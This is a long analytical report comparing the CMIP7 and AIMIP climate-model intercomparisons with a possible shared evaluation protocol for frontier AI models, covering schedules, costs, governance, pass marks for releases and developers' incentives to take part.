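| Causes of past climate change | 1,548 |
| Cloud feedbacks and other carbon dioxide levels | 796 |
| Carbon cycle | 600 |
| Seven future scenarios to 2100 | 553 |
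| Further forcing runs | 532 |
| Ten-year forecasts, land, past climates and geoengineering | 422 |
| **Fast Track total** | **6,215** |

If a small center's model simulates five years a day and its computer can handle only one run at a time, the DECK would take 231 days. A center that could run several simulations at once might finish in 80 days, because the other coupled runs can start once the control run reaches year 100. The 300-year length of the carbon dioxide run is only a recommendation, so the small center could stop it at 150 years and shorten the control run to match, which would reduce the DECK to about 880 years, or 176 days.

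Preparation can double the time needed. A 1,000-year spin-up would add 200 days, and the model has to be tuned first. CAP7, the German contribution to CMIP7, reported in late 2025 that tuning was still unfinished after a year. Tuning had used most of the project's processor allocation but hardly any of its storage, because the main simulations were still to come. Eighteen of the 28 centers in the 2024 survey also planned to run their models from both emissions and concentrations. A second control and historical run would add at least 440 simulated years.

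### Whether the new design is slimmer

The compulsory part of CMIP has grown with the addition of the piClim runs. The data request is about as long as before, and the full Fast Track is more than five times the size of the DECK.

A center can reduce its work by running only the DECK and CMIP's two highest-priority scenarios, a total of 1,313 simulated years, and by leaving out whole groups of variables. Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), writing for the climate website Carbon Brief, expected more than 30 centers to contribute over 5 petabytes to CMIP7. That is about a third of the CMIP6 archive, although the final total could be much higher.

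Dunne and colleagues cite several climate scientists who want a bigger change, arguing that a permanent service could meet governments' needs better than a research project. One center similarly complained in the 2024 survey that the Fast Track's unclear status encouraged some groups to put more background science into it. The center wanted a limited, operational Fast Track so that it could get on with improving its model. The table partly supports this complaint, since the future scenarios make up less than a tenth of the Fast Track. But the rest isn't all background research, because past IPCC reports also made wide use of the runs on the causes of climate change.

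The submissions so far can't answer the question, and the number of small centers that finish will be a better test. In mid-November, EERIE's *All things CMIP7* (2026) announced a seminar by a European modeling project on results from data that centers had submitted to the archive or were about to submit.

### The CMIP7 calendar

Almost every step before the simulations was late. The planned date for the design paper comes from CMIP (2023), and most of the other dates come from CMIP's later notices to modeling centers.

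| Step | Planned | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Design paper | 2024 | October 1, 2025 |
| Archive opens for CMIP7 data | before the end of 2025 | June 4, 2026 |
| All inputs for the first two scenarios | January 2026 | April 14, 2026 |
| Data from about 14 centers for studies of climate impacts | July 1, 2026 | some data in the archive or on the way by mid-November |
| Wider publication of simulations | end of 2026 | still to come |
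| Deadline for papers for the next IPCC report | March 15, 2027 | still to come |

The delays arose partly because some inputs depend on others. The ozone and nitrogen files for each scenario had to wait for other datasets, which were also late. Respondents to the CMIP6 survey had suggested allowing three years to produce the forcings. Dunne and colleagues note that the groups who make them have no structural funding.

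Errors in the input files add more time. In February 2026 CMIP announced that ozone levels jumped between the control file and the historical file. The corrected historical file had about 10% more ozone. CMIP advised centers that prescribe ozone to rerun both simulations if they could, but four days later it recommended the old file for the control run after all. Repeating the historical run alone would take the small center above 34 days. In April CMIP reported that an earlier version of the scenario emissions had set all fire emissions to zero. Centers that had used those values had to start their scenario runs again, and those that had begun earliest had the most to redo.

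These delays affect other researchers too. ISIMIP, a project that uses climate model output to study the impacts of climate change, wrote to the centers in April that it had "not yet given up the hope" of contributing to the next IPCC report. It asked for any finished historical runs so it could start adjusting its methods before the scenarios arrived. At the start of September, *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) reported that groups were "just getting started" on the full simulations.

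The final deadline isn't entirely firm either. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that governments again put off deciding when to publish the IPCC's reports. But *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists four proposed timetables, all of which put the physical science report in April or May 2028. The main dispute is over the other two reports, so researchers can't count on much extra time for CMIP7 papers.

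### How much AI changes during one cycle

Frontier AI developers release new models much faster than CMIP completes a phase. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and Epoch AI had published test results for Claude Fable 5.2 by November 17, so the two releases were at most 23 weeks apart. The Business Times reported in November that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost access to advanced chips abroad. That implies a current gap of roughly six months. Outside testers get much less time, from about a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to the 20 business days in the European code of practice. CMIP tells centers to begin registering their models about a month before they prepare their data.

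METR measures progress by the length of task that a model can complete half the time, with length defined as how long the task takes a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months, mainly on software tasks. Public models had reached up to 27 hours. If the rate stayed constant, the number of doublings in any period would be its length in months divided by 3.6:

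| Period | Months | Doublings | Task length multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 business days | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Six-month cycle | 6 | 1.7 | 3 |
| CMIP7 design paper to IPCC deadline | 17.5 | 4.9 | 29 |
| Five-year cycle | 60 | 16.7 | about 100,000 |

This is an illustration, not a forecast. Multiplying 27 hours by 100,000 gives about 1,350 years of full-time work, which nobody could check by timing people on the task. The contrast between the rows is more useful. A test designed for today's models might still distinguish between models after six months, but few tests would after five years.

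A slow cycle does less harm in climate science than in AI because old climate simulations stay useful. An AI evaluation from five years ago mostly describes models that people have stopped using. It can still show how much the field has progressed, but it can't help anyone decide whether to release a new model.

### Ways to shorten the cycle

With a standing protocol, developers would not have to wait for the next round. Each would run the same tests whenever it had a new model, and the archive would accept results at any time. CMIP is moving in this direction. It designed CMIP7 to let centers take part at different times, and it plans to extend the historical forcings to 2025 and perhaps later. But in the 2024 survey, centers worried about overly frequent updates and asked CMIP to freeze the Fast Track's inputs so that simulations would stay comparable. AI testers would face the same conflict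 between updating tests and keeping results comparable whenever they replaced leaked or easy tasks.

Automation helps with the work after submission, as in CMIP7's Rapid Evaluation Framework. AI testing is easier to automate because a program can give a model thousands of tasks as soon as the developer provides access. But faster analysis would not have fixed CMIP7's main delays, which came from late or faulty inputs and an unfinished archive. The pace of an AI intercomparison would depend on how quickly people could write tasks, agree on definitions and investigate strange results.

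Rerunning older models on each new version of the tests would make scores comparable across versions. If an old model scored 60% on last year's tasks and scores 45% on this year's, a new model that scores 60% on this year's tasks is better, even though the two published scores are identical. Six of the centers in the 2024 survey planned something similar for the Fast Track, by running both a CMIP6-class model and a newer one. For AI, the comparison works only over short periods. At METR's rate, an 18-month-old model can handle tasks only about one thirty-second as long as today's best model can, so it might fail nearly everything in a new set. Testers would need a series of models released perhaps six months apart, and developers would have to keep the old ones available.

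Results from testing before release can affect the decision to release a model, but the model may still be changing. CMIP7's ozone error shows the risk of starting with something unfinished. Evaluators could reduce that risk by running their longest tests on a nearly finished model and repeating a few short ones on the final version. If the scores on the repeated tests differed by more than chance would explain, the developer would have to give the evaluators more time or release the model without a complete evaluation.

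CMIP7 separates urgent experiments from the rest, and this is probably the most useful part of it to copy. CMIP asked centers to start with its highest and lowest emissions scenarios, partly because impact researchers needed them first. An AI protocol could likewise schedule a few tests of dangerous abilities in the week or month before release and leave detailed comparisons of how the models work for later. Those comparisons would still be worth doing, but nobody should present them as grounds for a release that has already happened.

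### What large agent evaluations cost

Simple tests have become very cheap to run. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of reaching 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. At those prices, the cost of running 10,000 questions would have fallen from $3,000 to $4.

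Agents cost more because they may work for hours, read many files and call tools hundreds of times. The price varies widely with the task and the model, but an assumed $10 per attempt gives a sense of scale:

| Evaluation | Attempts | Cost at $10 each |
|---|---|---|
| One model, 500 tasks, five attempts each | 2,500 | $25,000 |
| One model, 10,000 tasks, five attempts each | 50,000 | $500,000 |
| Fifty models, 10,000 tasks, five attempts each | 2.5 million | $25 million |

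If a task cost $100 per attempt, each figure would be ten times larger. The savings that Epoch AI describes apply to reaching a score that an earlier model has already reached, so most of those savings would also be lost if only the newest and most capable models were tested.

Human time may become the larger expense. To find out how long a task takes a skilled person, testers must pay people to do it or estimate. If three people each did 100 tasks of 27 hours, at an assumed $100 an hour, it would cost $810,000. At METR's doubling time, tasks would be about ten times as long after a year, and timing people on those would cost about $8 million. Testers could use estimates or fewer people, but their results would be less certain.

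The largest developers could easily pay for any of this, and they run their own models for less than outsiders pay. A well-funded government institute could afford a large evaluation of a few models. Most university groups and small nonprofits could not afford to repeat the full set for every release, so they would depend on free access or other groups' results. Small developers of open models would also struggle if the protocol required 10,000 tasks. A compulsory core of 500 tasks would let them take part for about $25,000 a model, and a shared fund could pay for those that still couldn't afford it.

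## Who decides the protocol

In CMIP, committees of volunteer scientists choose which experiments are compulsory, which are optional and what every file must contain. Many of these scientists work for the centers whose models CMIP compares.

### From the sponsors to the task teams

Three organizations sponsor the World Climate Research Programme (WCRP): the World Meteorological Organization, UNESCO's Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission, and the International Science Council, a nongovernmental association of scientific bodies. According to Pielke's *The World's Most Important Science Advisory Committee*, an essay critical of how climate scientists run CMIP, the sponsors jointly choose the 18 volunteers on the WCRP's Joint Scientific Committee. A WCRP project, Earth System Modelling and Observations (ESMO), sits below the committee and covers climate modeling as a whole.

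| Body | Who chooses the members | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Scientific Committee | the three sponsors | approves recommendations, budgets and appointments to steering groups |
| ESMO steering group | the committee approves nominations | manages working groups and panels |
| Working Group on Coupled Modelling | the ESMO steering group | endorsed the CMIP7 experiments |
| CMIP Panel | its co-chairs propose, the working group approves | designs the DECK and the Fast Track |
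| Infrastructure Panel | its co-chairs propose, the parent body approves | sets file formats, permitted names and publication rules |
| Task teams | mostly open calls | draft proposals for the two panels |

The CMIP International Project Office, which the European Space Agency has hosted in Britain since 2022, organizes the meetings, open calls and consultations.

Higher bodies do sometimes use their power to refuse. WCRP (2026) reports that in April the Joint Scientific Committee held back two nominations to another project's steering group because poorer countries had too little representation. But under WCRP's *WIP Terms of Reference* (2024), the Infrastructure Panel could treat a decision as approved if the working group's representative hadn't answered after a month and two reminders. The panel looks for consensus and, if it can't reach it, needs a two-thirds majority with at least 75%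 of voting members taking part. On a panel of eight, four votes out of six could therefore decide a matter.

WCRP has been rearranging this structure. The Infrastructure Panel used to report to the working group and now reports to the ESMO steering group, under rules published in October 2025 (WCRP, 2025). By April 2026, WCRP's *Earth System Modelling & Observations* listed CMIP alongside the working group instead of under it. The working group has new members and a new forum where centers discuss how they build their models. In March 2025, CMIP (2025) still called the working group "the decision-making body". It's unclear whether the group keeps the final say over experiments.

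Some of the most important contributors have no formal place in the structure. CMIP's *Update report for the WCRP Joint Scientific Committee* (2025) describes the groups that produce the forcings as an informal consortium and requests a mandate for them. CMIP (2026) planned to set up a forcings panel and wanted a more structured relationship with the economists and energy modelers who write the emissions scenarios.

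### How the Fast Track got into the protocol

CMIP6 endorsed whole MIPs, while CMIP7 picks single experiments from them for its Assessment Fast Track. Dingley, O'Rourke and colleagues (2024), in *CMIP Annual Report 2023-2024*, describe how the CMIP Panel made that choice, and the dates on the published design paper complete the story:

| Date | Step | Who had a say |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | a task team lists possible experiments | the team, its stakeholder group and the leaders of the MIPs |
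| September 2023 | the team presents its list | the CMIP Panel |
| December 2023 | the Panel releases a first version | modeling centers |
| February 2024 | a second consultation opens | anyone, with extra questions for the centers |
| March 2024 | the Panel settles the list in Hamburg | the Panel, then the working group, which endorses it the same week |
| December 2024 | public review of the design paper begins | the journal's reviewers and anyone who comments |
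| October 2025 | the journal publishes the paper | |

The centers saw the list two months before the public did. Outside reviewers came last, nine months after the working group endorsed the experiments, so they could more easily improve the explanation than change the selection. The group took only days to endorse the experiments, which suggests that the consultations had already settled most disagreements.

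The centers' influence also shows in how CMIP7 handles carbon dioxide emissions. The Panel wanted more models to run from emissions instead of prescribed concentrations, because governments control emissions. But some models can't do this, so Dunne and colleagues give separate instructions for models that use concentrations, emissions or both. This avoids excluding any center but makes the protocol more complicated. For example, a model that runs only from emissions has no prescribed concentration to quadruple in abrupt-4xCO2, so its center can quadruple the average concentration from its own control run. The starting concentrations then differ slightly between models, but this probably matters little because the forcing depends mainly on the ratio between the old and new concentrations.

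### When the groups being compared write the test

CMIP lists 11 former members of its Panel. Nine worked at institutions that build global climate models, and the 11 were spread across six countries, all of them rich. In 2024 the two co-chairs came from the Princeton laboratory that built the CM4 model and from Britain's Met Office, which has its own model.

WCRP can't make any modeling center take part. National governments pay for the centers, so WCRP has no funding to withhold. Its main sanction is to keep a center's results out of the CMIP archive if the center hasn't run the DECK or met the file rules. Even this depends on the data centers of the Earth System Grid Federation (ESGF), with which WCRP had no formal agreement as of April 2026. The Joint Scientific Committee has asked its staff to work on one.

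One good reason to let the centers write the protocol is that people who run climate models know how long a control run needs to be and which requests will waste months of computing. Another is that a center is more likely to give up a year of computer time for experiments it helped choose, and WCRP has no other way to get that time. Letting the centers write the protocol hasn't kept the test easy. CMIP7 made the piClim runs compulsory, even though they expose differences in forcing that a center might prefer to leave unmeasured.

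However, centers can also leave out requirements they would find awkward. For example, Dunne and colleagues set no limit on how much a control run may drift. They report that CM4 had the largest drift in ocean heat in CMIP6, at about 0.4 watts per square meter, or a tenth of the forcing from doubling carbon dioxide. Dunne, the lead author, works at the laboratory that built CM4. Nothing suggests that this is why they set no limit, since the paper gives the figure openly and earlier phases had no limit either. But a strict limit would need support from the people whose models might fail it.

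Users of the data have less say than the centers. Regional modelers and climate-impact researchers have representatives on the CMIP Panel, but only its core members make decisions. Poorer countries have even less say. The Panel's members from Benin and Mexico joined in 2024, after an open call aimed at regions that had never had a member. The call drew more than 40 strong applications, so the earlier gap wasn't due to a shortage of qualified people. On the Infrastructure Panel, all eight full members in September 2025 worked in Europe or North America, according to CMIP's *WCRP ESMO Infrastructure Panel (WIP)*.

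Part of the reason is probably that the work is unpaid. In July 2026 WCRP advertised for two people to lead a new panel and expected each to spend at least 15% of full-time hours on it, without pay. A large center can spare that much of someone's time more easily than a small university can.

Pielke makes a broader criticism, mostly about the scenarios. Of the 36 institutions he counts behind the CMIP7 scenario paper and dataset, one is in China, two are in India and two are in Africa. Two European institutes employ 16 of the dataset's 29 creators. Pielke also cites a study by Kanitkar and colleagues of 556 scenarios in the IPCC's last report. In every one, average income in regions with 60% of the world's people was still below the global average in 2050. This shows what a narrow group can take for granted, though it doesn't prove that a more diverse group would have written different scenarios.

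Some of Pielke's other complaints are mistaken or out of date. Pielke reports finding no public terms of reference for the CMIP Panel, but CMIP had published them in September 2024 (CMIP, 2024). CMIP also recruits Panel members through open calls and publishes a log of the proposals that its two panels accept or reject. Pielke's concern about consequences is better founded. A network of more than 140 central banks and financial supervisors has its own climate scenarios, which come from some of the same modelers, and banks use them in stress tests. A committee structure designed for research may not be accountable enough for that use.

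### What an AI protocol body could copy

Several of CMIP's procedures would need little change:

- A public log of decisions, including rejected proposals. Outsiders could then see whether developers had blocked a test.
- A first review of applicants without their names, followed by fixed terms. CMIP Panel members serve four years, with up to two extensions of two years each.
- Approval by default after a deadline and reminders, so that a parent body can't stop a decision by ignoring it.
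- A right for affected groups to speak without voting, which the Infrastructure Panel's rules allow for representatives of other bodies.

The most useful idea, and one of the newest, is to keep the people who build evaluation software from also governing it. WCRP's *Open call for Climate-Rapid Evaluation Framework Panel members* (2026) sets up a separate panel to govern the software that automatically compares CMIP7 models with observations, including which statistics and observations it uses. WCRP expects the software's developers to stay off the panel to avoid conflicts of interest, though they can join a technical team. The call doesn't bar staff of modeling centers, so the separation is incomplete. An AI body could also exclude anyone whose employer enters a model.

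An AI body should also pay its members. Otherwise developers could easily spare people for it, while universities and poorer countries would struggle to.

### Four ways to choose who sets the tests

| Who sets the tests | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developers jointly | they know how to run the models and are more likely to accept the results | they can leave out a test that all of them would fail |
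| Governments | they can make tests compulsory and use secret information about weapons | priorities change with the government, and rival countries may reject the results |
| Independent researchers | they have no model to sell | they may lack access to the models and money to check the tasks |
| A mixed panel | members can catch one another's mistakes | it can deadlock, or the best-funded members can dominate it |

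Developers' expertise is hard to replace. For example, OpenAI found many of the flaws in SWE-bench Verified, which it had released with the original SWE-bench researchers. But its audit covered only tasks that one of its own models had not solved consistently. Auditing those tasks is more likely to reveal tests that reject correct answers than tests that accept wrong ones. Independent researchers would have more reason to look for tests that accept wrong answers.

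A mixed panel is probably the best choice, but its voting rules matter. Suppose it has 12 members, all of them vote, and decisions need a two-thirds majority, or eight votes. If developers hold four seats, the other eight members can adopt a test that every developer opposes. If developers hold five, they can block any decision. Under a consensus rule, a single developer could block any decision. Developers who lose a vote can still refuse to take part unless a government compels them, so the panel would usually need to persuade them.

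Every center can read the whole CMIP protocol in advance, so Panel members gain little from seeing it first. An AI test, however, often depends on questions that developers haven't seen. Developers' staff could help decide how much time a model gets and which tools it can use, but they shouldn't help write the hidden questions.

### When a result can stop a release

Modeling centers design CMIP's experiments, but they don't control how others judge the results, and no result can stop a center from using its model. If a safety test can block an AI product, somebody has to set a pass mark in advance, and the product's developer has a financial interest in how high it is.

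This is a problem even if the developer is honest. Suppose that delaying a model costs C, that releasing a dangerous one causes harm H, and that p is the probability that the model is dangerous. Delay is worthwhile if the expected harm is greater than the cost:

pH > C, or p > C/H

If delay costs $100 million and the harm would be $10 billion, society should delay the model whenever p is above 1%. But suppose that the developer would pay for only a tenth of the harm and would bear the whole cost of delay. From its point of view H is $1 billion, so delay makes sense only when p is above 10%. A developer that set the pass mark in its own interest would release models with a risk between 1% and 10% that society would want it to hold back. (If customers also lost from the delay, society's threshold would be higher, and the gap would be smaller.)

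Rival developers wouldn't necessarily correct this. Each might like a test that only its competitors fail, but they can more easily agree on a lenient test that everyone passes.

Regulators of other products deal with such conflicts by excluding people with a stake. Pielke notes that the European Food Safety Authority, which assesses additives and pesticides, bars experts with active commercial ties to the affected industries. An AI body could apply that rule only where it is needed. Developers would help write the instructions for running a test and could challenge faulty questions. People with no stake in a model would write the hidden questions and grade the answers, and a government would set the pass mark, since it would have to enforce the result. Developers could have a larger role in comparisons that can't block a model, as modeling centers do in CMIP.

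## Why modeling centers volunteer and whether AI developers would

CMIP is voluntary, yet all the major climate modeling centers take part. In January 2024, all 25 centers that answered a survey said they planned to contribute to CMIP7, according to the CMIP International Project Office's *Fast Track v1 survey analysis* (2024). Centers that didn't plan to contribute had less reason to reply, but other evidence also suggests that taking part is worth the effort.

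### What the centers gain

The most visible reward is a place in the IPCC's reports. The first report, in 1990, used three coupled models, all American, to estimate how temperature would change over time. The 2007 report used 23 models from 11 countries, according to the National Academies' *A National Strategy for Advancing Climate Modeling* (2012). Four of the seven figures in the 2007 report's summary for governments came from CMIP results. Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues write that each group had to have its newest model ready for every CMIP phase if it wanted "to have a voice". Stevens (2024), in *A Perspective on the Future of CMIP*, calls serving the IPCC the project's "animating force".

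In 1999 CMIP's organizers asked modeling centers for many more variables in an extension called CMIP2+. They collected only 12 complete sets of output, and the results came too late for the IPCC's 2001 report. This is only weak evidence that centers take part because of the IPCC, since the extra work may explain both the low turnout and the delay.

Funders also influence whether centers volunteer, though the evidence is indirect. A 2018 review cited by WCRP put national investment in CMIP6 at more than $3 billion. That averages about $68 million for each of the 44 centers WCRP counted, although much of it paid for models that the centers would have built anyway. A government that spends this much probably expects its model to appear in the results. It can also end a center's participation, and Harvey reported in March that some American agencies might withdraw entirely.

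Centers also get free analysis of their models. Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues examined 280 papers that used CMIP5 results, from six journals, and found that 86 compared the models with observations. Another 98 tried to explain the models' behavior, but none looked in detail at the formulas inside the models. Outsiders therefore tell a center what its model gets wrong more often than what to fix.

Citations are a weaker reward. Each CMIP6 dataset has a permanent identifier, so other researchers can credit the center that produced it, as Henn and colleagues do for CM4. But a dataset citation probably helps a career less than a paper does. Dunne and colleagues complain that the centers carry most of the burden while the analysts get the credit.

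Professional norms are the hardest motive to measure. Almost every atmospheric modeling group had joined AMIP by 1995, and since then a center that stayed out would have had to explain why. Scientists who have worked with CMIP since early in their careers may also regard it as part of the job.

### When joining pays

Most of these rewards depend on what other centers do. Suppose n other centers take part. Each adds b to the value of joining, because it makes the comparison more informative and attracts more analysts. Each also adds s to the cost of staying out, because the absence becomes more noticeable. Joining takes effort worth C and risks unwelcome comparisons worth U. A center gains by joining if:

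bn − C − U > −sn, or n > (C + U)/(b + s)

If b = 2, s = 1, C = 8 and U = 4, the threshold is 12/3, or 4, so a center joins only if at least five others do. In a field of ten centers, the two stable outcomes are no participation and full participation. A center that joined alone would lose 12. When all ten take part, each gains 6, and one that left would lose 9 instead.

Outsiders can move the threshold:

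| Change | Threshold | What a center does |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | joins if at least five others do |
| A funder pays half the cost of the effort | 2.7 | joins if at least three others do |
| A buyer offers participants a contract worth 13 | below 0 | joins even if nobody else does |
| A regulator fines absentees 13 | below 0 | joins even if nobody else does |
| A funder's cuts triple the cost of the effort | 9.3 | stays out even if all nine others join |

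The numbers are invented, but the history of CMIP fits the pattern. The US Department of Energy provided computer time when joining AMIP brought little prestige, which lowered C. The IPCC's use of the results later raised b and s, and by then most of the field had joined.

With the same numbers, an intercomparison of five AI developers would never start, because at most four others could join any one developer. In such a small field, both the participation of each rival and a bad result would probably matter more.

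### What a developer would risk

The largest difference between modeling centers and AI developers is in what they lose from a poor result. A center whose model simulates too much tropical rain usually keeps its funding, while a developer whose model comes last may lose customers to the one that comes first. Developers therefore have a reason to join if they expect to lead and to stay away if they expect to trail. They already publish benchmark scores with almost every new model, so they don't object to comparison as such. But in a shared evaluation they would give up the freedom to choose the tests, the harness and the number of trials.

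Secrecy is a smaller obstacle than it looks, because a developer could run a shared protocol without revealing its weights or training methods, just as a modeling center can take part while keeping its code private. The archive could also restrict access to the answers most useful to rivals.

Legal liability could discourage or encourage participation. If a shared test showed that a model gave dangerous help and the company released it anyway, people harmed by the model could use the result in court. But a company that skipped a test all its rivals had run might look careless. Liability is therefore likely to discourage developers from joining first, but to put pressure on the last holdout to join.

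Security is a concern mainly before a model is released. Each outsider with access to an unreleased model is another possible source of a leak. Testing a public model adds little risk unless the answers themselves are dangerous.

### The antitrust suit

Developers also have to consider whether they can legally cooperate at all. On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, in breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against agreements that restrain competition. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they want an injunction and triple damages.

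The plaintiffs rely entirely on public statements and press reports. On September 12, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down, and leaders at the other three companies publicly agreed the same day. Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered that the companies did not need to wait for one, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request as proof that the companies knew the risk, and the decision to go ahead as proof of intent. If a court accepts this reasoning, a company that publicly asks whether a joint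 test is legal could supply evidence against itself.

However, the suit concerns the pace of development, not testing. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own and object only to an agreement to do so (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). A protocol like CMIP's would commit developers to run the same tests and publish the results, but each would still decide for itself what to release. The legal risk would probably be greater if they also agreed to hold back any model that failed, or privately exchanged results for unreleased models. They could reduce the risk by letting an outside body run the tests and a government set any pass mark.

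Legal uncertainty can deter companies even from cooperation that a court would allow. Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warned of this before the suit and named joint safety testing as one of the activities at risk. In the last weeks of the Biden administration, the US antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *CEI Comments on Collaboration Guidelines Request for Information*. In February 2026 the agencies asked for advice on new guidelines. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which favors free markets, wants explicit protection for joint work on AI safety and cybersecurity. The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, asks for clearer rules on several kinds of cooperation, including safety testing.

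A shared protocol may not need a formal antitrust exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Antitrust* page features a panel on whether competitors can cooperate on AI safety under existing law or need clearer guidance from regulators.

### Whether one volunteer would shame the rest

Some advocates of independent testing expect competition to lead AI developers to volunteer. They argue that once one developer submits its models, it can present itself as more open than its rivals, and any rival that refuses will stand out.

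In principle, developers can be pushed to publish their safety levels by what customers assume about those that don't. Suppose ten developers have safety levels from 1 to 10 that customers can't see, and customers assume that any silent developer is average among the silent ones. That average starts at 5.5, so developers 6 to 10 gain by publishing. The average among the rest is then 3, so developers 4 and 5 publish too, and the process continues until only the least safe developer is silent. But if publishing is burdensome enough that developers do it only to gain more than 2 points, five of the ten stay silent. Customers also have to notice the silence, which is harder when every developer already advertises scores of its own.

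Euro NCAP is the usual historical example. Carmakers called its top rating unattainable, but Volvo earned it soon afterward. Manufacturers now take part voluntarily because good ratings increase sales.

That history is weaker support than it appears. Volvo's success disproved a complaint about how hard the tests were, but it doesn't show that other carmakers cooperated because Volvo had. More importantly, a testing organization can buy a car from a dealer and crash it without the maker's consent. The AI equivalent is testing a public model through its ordinary interface, which Epoch AI and others already do. A developer's consent matters for things outsiders can't buy, such as an unreleased model or a version without safeguards. If a developer refuses access to those, outsiders can't test them and publish a bad rating anyway.

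OpenAI's pledge to admit embedded evaluators followed Anthropic's. This is some evidence that a rival's example can lead an AI developer to make such a promise, though not necessarily to keep it.

### AIMIP, the nearest trial

Technology companies have joined AIMIP, the intercomparison of AI weather and climate models that Nikolay Koldunov of Germany's Alfred Wegener Institute and Christian Lessig of the European weather center ECMWF proposed in late 2024. In *Recommendations for Comprehensive and Independent Evaluation of Machine Learning-Based Earth System Models*, Ullrich, Barnes and colleagues (2024) noted that many climate scientists doubted that AI models could handle conditions outside their training data, and recommended regular intercomparisons under a trusted independent party.

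Each entrant had to simulate the atmosphere from October 1978 to December 2024 five times, with small variations, using observed ocean surface conditions. It then had to repeat the simulations with the ocean 2°C and then 4°C warmer. The organizers asked for temperature, humidity and winds at seven levels, plus conditions near the surface. Entrants could train the learned parts of their models only on 1979 to 2014 data from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. A typical entry was about 190 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a laptop.

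Six groups entered eight models. Henn and colleagues compared them with ERA5 and with CM4, the conventional model from Princeton:

| Entrant | Model | Warming in 2015–2024 | Response to a warmer ocean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ai2 | ACE2.1-ERA5 | underestimated | land cools, which is implausible |
| ArchesWeather group | ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen | captured fairly well | warming, but no extra warming over land |
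| NVIDIA | cBottle-1.3 | underestimated | land cools |
| University of Washington and NVIDIA | DLESyM | captured fairly well | close to CM4 |
| University of Maryland | MD-1.5 | underestimated | land cools |
| Google Research | NeuralGCM and NeuralGCM-HRD | captured fairly well | close to CM4 (HRD version) |

The AI models did best at reproducing the average climate of the recent past. *Introducing AIMIP* (Henn, 2026) reports that the most accurate ones had half the error of the conventional model, CM4, in quantities such as near-surface air temperature. But the AI models had trained on ERA5, the dataset Henn and colleagues used to score them, while CM4 had not been tuned to it.

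The protocol may have caused one of the failures. An earlier version of Ai2's model captured the warming trend when it received carbon dioxide as an input. Henn and colleagues think the new version probably missed the trend because AIMIP barred that input. The rule stopped models from using carbon dioxide levels to infer the date. But Beucler, Neelin and colleagues argue in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* (2026) that an AI climate model must let researchers vary influences such as greenhouse gases independently, and AIMIP's first phase could not test this.

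The journal's reviewers disagreed about the results. One considered the paper ready to publish. The other, in *Reviewer Comments on “AIMIP Phase 1”*, asked for major revisions and made several criticisms:

- AIMIP had no single scientific question. It compared whole systems that differed in many ways, so it could not show which design choices mattered.
- DLESyM had trained on data up to June 2016, so part of its test period was not new to it. The paper disclosed this, but the reviewer wanted the figures to mark it.
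- The conventional benchmark was one run of one model, and that run ended in 2014.
- Entrants applied the extra ocean warming in different ways, which may explain some of the disagreement between them.
- The project had promised to study extreme weather but mostly measured ordinary day-to-day variation.

The criticisms are fair, but most concern the interpretation, which other researchers can redo because the output is public. PCMDI already publishes its own interactive comparisons.

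AIMIP was also less independent than Ullrich and colleagues had recommended. Ai2 led the project and entered a model, and the same scientist ran Ai2's entry and evaluated all the others. There is no sign of favoritism, since the paper lists Ai2's model among the weakest on warming. Still, a frontier developer would be unlikely to let a rival evaluate its models.

### Why the companies joined, and why frontier AI is harder

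None of the companies explains in the paper why it joined, but the project's goals suggest a reason. AIMIP set out to raise the "visibility and credibility" of AI climate models, and Google and NVIDIA needed the trust of climate scientists who already had their own models. Joining also took little computing, because an AI model can simulate the climate with as little as a thousandth of the computing that a conventional model needs. Staff from every group that entered became authors of the paper, so the people who did the work got credit. This avoids the complaint about CMIP, but it also means that the entrants wrote their own evaluation.

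Frontier language models lack most of these advantages. Their developers already have customers and don't need an intercomparison to be taken seriously. AIMIP expected entrants to publish their weights, and several retrained their models to meet its limits on data. Retraining a frontier model for a comparison would be extremely expensive, and publishing its weights would give away the product. Google's willingness to enter a research model of the weather is therefore weak evidence that it would enter Gemini on similar terms.

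### Ranking the levers

If the ordinary rewards are too small, somebody has to change them. The levers below run from the most to the least promising for frontier developers over the next few years:

1. **Procurement.** A government or large company can demand shared results in its next contract. It needs no new law and no agreement between developers, and a big enough contract makes joining worthwhile even for the first volunteer. The demand fails if the buyer needs a particular model too badly to refuse it.
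2. **Law.** A legal duty reaches developers that no buyer can move. It would also answer one of the plaintiffs' points in the antitrust suit, that no agency had compelled the companies to act. It ranks second because legislation is slow and governments change their minds, although the European Union can already evaluate general-purpose models itself.
3. **Insurance.** An insurer could charge less for a model with good shared results, which would turn liability into a reason to test. But insurers need records of past losses to set prices, and the largest developers may prefer to cover their own.
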